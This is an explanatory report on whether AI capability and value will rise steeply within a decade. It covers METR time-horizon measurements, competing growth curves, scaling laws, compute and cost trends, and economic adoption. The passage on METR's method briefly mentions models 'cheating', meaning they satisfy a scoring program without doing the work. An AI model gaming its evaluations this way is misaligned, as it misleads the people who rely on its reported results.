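# Will AI Rise Steeply in Capability and Value Within a Decade? The Forecasts and the Evidence

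## What a steep rise in AI would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing software, translating a contract or proving a theorem. The best known today are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and, after further training, carry out tasks on request. They have improved quickly since about 2020, and many researchers, company heads and investors expect AI to become far more capable and valuable within roughly ten years. Others expect slower change, or a halt. These groups disagree partly about the facts and partly because they interpret the same predictions differently.

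### Four claims

The prediction bundles together four claims:

1. Capability, meaning what an AI system can do as measured by tests or by real work completed, rises fast.
2. The growth of capability accelerates.
3. The rise produces large economic value.
4. The people who pay for it earn a return on their money.

Suppose an AI system can do bookkeeping jobs that take a skilled accountant one hour, and the length of job it can do doubles every year. After five years it can handle jobs of 32 hours. Capability has risen fast, but the rise has not accelerated, because each doubling still took a year. Even if the doublings start to come faster and faster, the economic value can stay small. If the law requires an accountant to check and sign every set of books, and checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, businesses save little. If that rule is dropped and businesses save $100 billion a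 year, the developer's investors may still lose their money. If three rivals sell an equally good system, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running it, so customers keep nearly all of the saving and little remains to pay for the data centres.

Much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters comes from mixing of this kind, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. The study separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In a 2023 survey discussed in the study, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform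 people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Differences in wording alone shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than the 69 years between those two dates.

Claims about investors' returns also need their own evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology firms spend each year on AI infrastructure as a signal of what those firms expect, but they note that a firm may spend heavily only because falling behind a rival would be catastrophic. People easily assume that more capable AI will be profitable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the best-known graph of AI progress, includes an aside that the graph has presumably convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. The graph plots the length of software tasks that models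 can complete and includes no data on prices, costs or profits.

AI's economic value can also grow without the best systems becoming more capable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. If that holds for ten years, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today will need less than $1,000, and today's AI could spread through the economy.

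### Three shapes of growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, so its doubling time stays fixed. It is superexponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a finite date, though in practice some resource runs out first. S-shaped growth starts out almost like exponential growth, then slows towards a ceiling. Epidemics follow this pattern because they run out of people to infect. An S-curve's inflection point is where it stops getting steeper.

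Graphs of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale. Each centimetre on this scale multiplies the value by the same factor, instead of adding a fixed amount such as ten hours, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, superexponential growth curves upward, and S-shaped growth flattens out. On an ordinary scale, an exponential curve always seems to start rising steeply just before the graph ends, whatever year that is.

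The choice of scale matters because AI capability has no natural unit. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same progress can appear as a steady climb in the ECI and an exponential climb in the time horizon. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) therefore advises checking the units before interpreting a trend.

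Here is a worked example. Start with a time horizon of one hour and let it grow under three different rules:

- **Exponential:** it doubles every year, so after *t* years it is 2^*t* hours.
- **Superexponential:** the first doubling takes 1.1 years, and each later doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before.
- **S-shaped:** it starts by doubling about once a year but has a ceiling of 400 hours, so after *t* years it is 400 × 2^*t* / (399 + 2^*t*).

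| Year | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) | S-shaped (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 74 | 55 |
| 8 | 256 | 449 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,608 | 288 |

For five years the three curves stay within about ten per cent of one another. By year 10 the S-curve has reached about seven weeks of full-time work, the exponential about six months, and the superexponential about a year and three-quarters. Nobody could have told them apart in year 5, because the errors in real measurements are much larger than ten per cent. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a doubling time of 195.8 days on its original set of tasks, with a range from 162 to 223, so one year's growth could be anything from threefold to nearly fivefold.

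Much the same puzzle arose with real data in 2026. METR had fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models, finding that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the same figures for 15 models and puts the inflection point in June 2025. The paper then builds a second model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the later technique of training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. This second model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, after which METR's curve keeps climbing and the second model's flattens.

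Their S-curve fitted the past more closely than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided. They fitted the time horizon itself, which gives most weight to the few newest models with the largest values, whereas METR fitted its logarithm, which gives every doubling equal weight. Both groups also tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the next model released landed well off the flattening curve (a sigmoid is an S-curve). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), still found fast improvement.

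The plateau did not come when predicted, but the mechanism that Ge and colleagues describe remains plausible. A series of S-curves, each starting before the last one flattens, looks exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving. The airspeed record rose this way through several generations of engine, until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

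The data are also consistent with faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but several upward-bending curves predicted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

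The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that anyone with no theory of why AI improves should by default expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If the present trend began seven years ago, in 2019, the chance that it survives another *s* years is 7 / (7 + *s*). That gives a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years and a 41 per cent chance that it lasts at least ten more. The rule is crude because it depends on when one dates the start and ignores what is known about the cost of sustaining the trend.

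### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

A better forecast has to account for the inputs to AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. Inference compute is the number they use to run the trained model each time it handles a request, and a model that reasons at length before answering needs more of it. Algorithmic efficiency measures the quality of the methods. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a better method counts as additional compute.

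Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, warning that every factor is uncertain. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

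That figure is for inputs, and capability may respond weakly to them. If every equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth in effective compute a year produces one step a year, and capability grows linearly. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Economists describe such responses with elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Doubling the output takes twice the input if the elasticity is 1, and four times the input if it is 0.5. Much of the argument about AI depends on elasticities that nobody knows well: those of capability to compute, revenue to capability, and research progress to research effort.

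### Where the idea came from

The idea of a steep rise in AI is much older than today's systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later took up the argument, notes that many people have questioned it. Its weak point is speed, because machines that design better machines could still make slower and slower progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor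 Vinge quotes in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. A second version of the idea dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws, formulas relating a language model's error to the compute, data and parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that go into it. The error fell so regularly as these grew that one could forecast better models by forecasting bigger budgets, without assuming that any machine would improve itself. Many current forecasts of a very steep rise combine the two versions. In these forecasts, purchased compute improves AI until it can do AI research, and AI then designs better AI as Good described.

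### The main positions

People who expect a rapid takeoff think that loop is close. Once AI does most AI research, they argue, years of progress could fit into months, and much of it could happen inside a few companies before outsiders notice. Their best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading developer. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capability was advancing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The study is also stronger evidence for fast progress than for an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates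 from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating after that without more compute. A shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress, however much the other inputs improve.

Others, whom Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics, accept fast technical progress but doubt that the economy will keep pace. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, because owners had to reorganise their plants around it. Regulation, legal liability and the slow work of changing an organisation could hold AI back in the same way. Against this, the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up takes minutes, far less time than rebuilding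 a hospital's or a bank's procedures around AI. A capable enough AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption.

The remaining camp expects a technical plateau or a financial bust. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that enlarging language models will not produce human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. Developers may also run out of good human-written text to train on, between 2026 and 2032 by one estimate that Sarma and colleagues cite, though AI-generated text may fill the gap. In a bust, investors can lose their money while capability is still climbing, as in the bookkeeping example. Tighter credit or a public backlash could also cut off funds. Losing funds would then slow the growth in capability, since rising spending pays for much of the growth in compute. If spending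 only stopped growing, the other two factors in Genewein and colleagues' estimate would still multiply effective compute 4.5-fold a year, provided that researchers could keep finding better methods without ever-larger experiments.

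## How fast AI capability is rising

METR's graph of time horizons is the best-known evidence that AI capability is rising fast. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents, models that carry out a task step by step with software tools, typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

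### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less than usual.
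2. METR runs the model six times on every task, generally with the same instructions the people had. A program scores each run. Reviewers then look through suspicious runs for cheating, where the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, which is the headline time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

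The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

A more capable model has a higher *α* for a given *β*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. If a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and *β* is 0.6, it completes about 35 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 65 per cent of 2.5-hour tasks. It completes at least 80 per cent of tasks only when they take about one hour or less.

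A model that fails a task will usually fail it again, even if it succeeds on half of all attempts at tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83 per cent were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent.

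The people METR times also know nothing about the task beyond the instructions, though they have about five years' experience on average. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The task must also be a single, coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

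### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR and found a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and reported a faster recent trend. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The last column of this table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

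| Published | Models counted | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold |
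| November 2026 | Recent public models | New, longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The fall in doubling time from seven months to 131 days reflects both faster AI progress and a change in the tasks used to measure it. On the original tasks, counting only models released since 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. The rest of the fall, from 165 days to 131, came mostly from changing the tasks. On the enlarged set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in kind from the original ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

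The two sets share 155 tasks (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026), so their agreement on the general trend is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets were independent.

The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models could finish tasks that take a person several working days. The two figures come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the change.

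The table is also evidence on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the January update, estimated that horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, or growing about tenfold a year. METR's figure for November is almost the same. If the doubling time had been shortening steadily, the November figure would be clearly lower, so progress seems to have sped up once, around 2024, and kept roughly the same pace since. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the pace rose again in autumn 2026, but the public data cannot show whether it did.

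### What could be wrong with the ruler

The data are weakest for the longest tasks, which are needed to measure the newest models. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The shortage of long tasks also makes the results uncertain, because when a model succeeds on nearly every task, the test shows only that its limit lies somewhere beyond them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

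When models can complete nearly all of a set of tasks, small choices in the analysis also affect the results more. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by as much as 20 per cent while hardly changing those of older ones. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks introduced in November raised that limit, but according to Faisal, most of the figures for how long they take humans are again estimates. The newest horizons therefore depend heavily on experts' guesses about how long the work would take.

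ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves changed a great deal. If METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere between about four and 23 hours.

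On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every human time by 2.3 moves every model up by the same distance and does not change the slope. METR averages only successful attempts, which has a similar effect. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so the recorded times are too short. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent.

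An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. An ordinary professional would then need longer on those tasks than METR recorded, so the true horizons of recent models would be longer and their growth faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not released the necessary data. Most of the long tasks have only estimated times, and if experts overestimated them, that would cause the opposite error. The finding that doubling times are robust is good evidence against random errors in the human times, but much weaker evidence against errors that grow with task length.

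Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that a task that takes a person longer is always harder for an AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which they fitted to results on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, and the curve was close to straight elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. The curve also predicted success better than METR's formula on tasks left out of the fitting.

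The overall trend still holds. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, using a score that isn't measured in time. After rescaling, those scores almost coincided with METR's published horizons. The time labels on METR's graph are therefore unreliable for models with horizons between about two and 15 minutes, but the graph's rise closely matches the growth in the models' general ability on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty continues for tasks longer than those they studied. If difficulty levels off again at, say, 50 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement.

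Reliability is harder to track. METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw them diverge in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had jumped, while its 80% horizon lay close to the straight line through earlier models. Some commenters took this as a sign that noise had inflated the 50% figure. The 80% figure is not a reliable check on this, though. As METR (2026) explains, the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately. Getting better at very long tasks flattens a model's curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

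The enlarged set also does not show which growth curve will hold, because the four compared in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit it about equally well.

### Beyond software tasks

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looked for similar trends in other domains, including science questions, the use of ordinary computer programs and self-driving. It found broadly similar exponential growth, with a good deal of noise in each domain, but the horizons themselves differed greatly. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a horizon of a day in programming may have a horizon of only minutes in some other kind of work.

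A critic whose reply appears in Transformer gives this agreement little weight. The critic argues that many of the other benchmarks also use artificial tasks and guesses at how long tasks take people, and that AI developers train their models hard on all of them. If the benchmarks share the same errors, finding the same trend in ten of them does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. The critic seems right about the guessed times and the training. But training a model on programming does make it better at programming, so the objection does not show that the growth is an illusion. It does make the benchmarks weaker evidence about work that developers have not trained their models to do.

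The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI builds it with item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best predict the models' scores. Suppose model A gets 90 per cent on an easy test and model B gets 60 per cent on a hard one. If other models that took both tests averaged 95 per cent on the easy one and 40 per cent on the hard one, B is probably more capable. Because the index combines so many tests, a point on it has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

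The ECI has been rising about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and METR's horizons sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI cautions against reading this as a general speed-up. The three measures on which it found acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models work without external tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised. However, it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML V2 results to compare with.

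The lack of a natural unit limits all these measures. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that one more point on an index, or one more doubling of a time horizon, may stand for a large improvement at one level and a small one at another. Some measures also reach a limit. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early Midjourney models about 71 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time for models released since 2025. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so this test can barely register further progress. If Lewis is right, nobody can say in general whether AI capability is growing exponentially, though it is still possible to say that models complete longer software tasks than they did a year ago.

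### Real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as the professional's. As of October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

The index is harder to dismiss than another programming score because the work is real and the standard is a paid professional's result. But developers have released much stronger models since October 2025, so that first score is weak evidence of what today's systems can do.

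In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's jobs. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index. The two results are compatible because benchmark tasks come with full instructions and a clear measure of success, while work inside an organisation draws on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of what colleagues want. This is consistent with METR's warning about people new to a project.

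The developers' own data support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, tried to measure the difference from figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly five and 11 hours. The exact ratios are unreliable because they compare different tasks and different ways of judging success. But even if Naam's ratios were five times too large, the estimates from METR's graph would still overstate what the models can reliably do in those offices more than sixfold.

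Naam also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. If so, horizons are growing much more slowly on real tasks than on METR's tasks, and METR's 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to office work in general.

METR had seen signs of this earlier. The agents it tested did worse on "messier" tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on a program's score. Code can pass every automatic test and still not be good enough for any colleague to accept.

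### Judgment

The length of checkable tasks that AI systems can complete keeps rising. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because of a strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Some of the doubt about such systems concerns work that nobody can check quickly, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

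For its November update, METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

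Even so, models improved at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it had rated every model of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR used none of the designs, so the bar was evidently lower than producing something it would use. METR has too few tasks of this kind to work out a growth rate, and the change in rating could reflect a large improvement or a modest one that happened to cross the bar.

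The gap probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and quick feedback on each. A program can check within seconds whether code runs or a sum is right, but judging a research direction may take a year, and experts may still disagree. People or other models can grade such work, but people are slow and a model's grades are only as good as its judgment. The difficulty of grading could slow progress for a long time, or better training methods could get around it. Opus 5.5's result is slight evidence for the second possibility.

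The evidence for a steep rise is therefore strongest in software and other work whose results a computer can check. The length of the tasks that models can complete in such work has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, and this growth rate is more certain than any single estimate of that length. For self-contained freelance work, the Remote Labor Index's October 2025 score cannot by itself show how fast models are improving. In jobs that depend on inside knowledge or judgment, models have improved, but the best still fall short of competent people, and no one has yet measured how quickly they are catching up.

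## What each further gain in capability costs

METR's graph of time horizons leaves out cost, so a model that does a day's programming for $5 would appear at the same height as one that needs $5,000. Three curves add the missing information. The *frontier cost* is the cost of reaching a level of capability that no system has reached before. The *fixed-level cost* is the cost of reaching a level that some system has already reached. The *benefit* is what each level is worth to its users.

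Suppose the best AI agent this year needs $1,000 of computing to do a job that no earlier agent could do. Next year the same job costs $100, and a harder job that has just become possible costs $3,000. The cost of the original job has fallen tenfold, while the cost of the hardest job AI can do has tripled. Spending the $3,000 makes sense if a firm would otherwise pay $20,000 for the work, but not if the work is worth only $500.

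### The scaling law

The scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 describe the frontier cost of training. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, over and over, and its *loss* measures how wrong those predictions are on average. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with training compute roughly as

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*a*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, *C*₀ is a constant and *a* is about 0.05. Multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the loss by *k*^(−0.05). To halve the loss, a developer therefore needs *k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent.

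Effective compute can grow much faster than spending because chips and methods also improve. At the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow more than a million-fold in six years, while spending would rise about 240-fold.

Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text.

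Hoffmann's team also gave the loss a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. By their formula, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. The earlier figure of a million was for halving the total loss. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because that loss is about 1.94 and the floor is 1.69.

Developers now often train smaller models on much more text than Hoffmann's recipe calls for, because smaller models cost less to run. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length, which neither formula covers. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI (2026). Training costs meanwhile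 grow 3.5-fold a year, so each equal gain in the top score still requires a training run several times more expensive than the last.

### Ord's case that returns are poor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from the scaling laws. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, he grants that scaling up has been a great success but argues that the laws that inspired it show extremely poor returns. The laws became famous because they hold so regularly, but returns can be regular and still be poor. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers have already halved the error once by using a million times the compute. He said that another halving would take a million times more, and that the one after that probably wouldn't be feasible.

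Ord correctly calculates how much compute it takes to reduce a model's loss, but lower loss is not what people pay for. Users might not notice an 11 per cent fall in loss, or it might be the difference between a model that writes broken programs and one that writes working ones.

He also warns about charts that plot a benchmark score against compute on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the last, such as ten times as much, although the line makes the returns look steady. OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of this kind, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. On one, using about 100 times the inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. If a score of 20 per cent cost $1, then 50 per cent would cost $10 and 80 per cent $100.

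In the other chart, for reinforcement learning compute, the line was about half as steep, with 100 times the compute raising the score from 33 to 66 per cent. Ord concluded that developers would need 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. This matters because training is a one-time expense, while inference costs money every time the model does a job.

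Ord's extreme case is OpenAI's next model, o3. Running it at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, cost about $3,000 a puzzle, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026). Ord thinks someone on a gig-work website would solve one for less than $5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but gives the figure of 10,000 little weight, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a standard one.

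### What an AI agent costs by the hour

Ord next asked whether longer time horizons come from higher spending. He notes that since GPT-2 in 2019, models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters, and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold. If the cost of using AI for a task grows faster than the task's length, AI becomes less competitive with human workers even as its time horizon lengthens. He compares such progress to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

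In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculated an hourly rate for AI models by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need for that task. He used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with its budget. At first the horizon grows faster than the budget, so the hourly rate falls. Past a certain point the returns diminish, and eventually more spending barely extends the horizon.

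At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits they cost far more. Grok 4's hourly rate rose to $13, GPT-5's went from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where the model also fails half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

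The evidence is weaker than that, because the chart covers only a few models and the high figures for OpenAI's puzzled even Ord. METR had estimated them from the price of o1, so the true costs may be several times lower. Ord's method probably also inflates the hourly rates. A bigger budget can raise a model's measured horizon by letting it finish a few tasks much longer than that horizon. Suppose a model spends $10 on a four-hour task, and this success lifts its horizon to an hour and a half. Dividing $10 by 1.5 gives $6.67 an hour, although the model did the work for $2.50 an hour.

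A rising cost per task is not a bad sign if the tasks are getting larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates growth in task size from growth in cost relative to human labour. People pay more for a week's work than for an hour's, so only growth in cost relative to human labour would eventually make AI too expensive to use. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending on inference.

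Epoch AI objects mainly that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. His figures therefore show the cost of a capability when it is new, and that cost falls quickly afterwards. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a technique called distillation. They also write software that produces each token more cheaply, buy better chips, and teach models to reason in fewer words. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of fivefold a year.

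Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of a given AI capability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. If so, high initial costs would delay the wide use of a new capability by a year or two but not prevent it.

### How fast the price of a fixed level falls

Epoch AI's more careful estimate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched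 that score for 0.04 cents a question.

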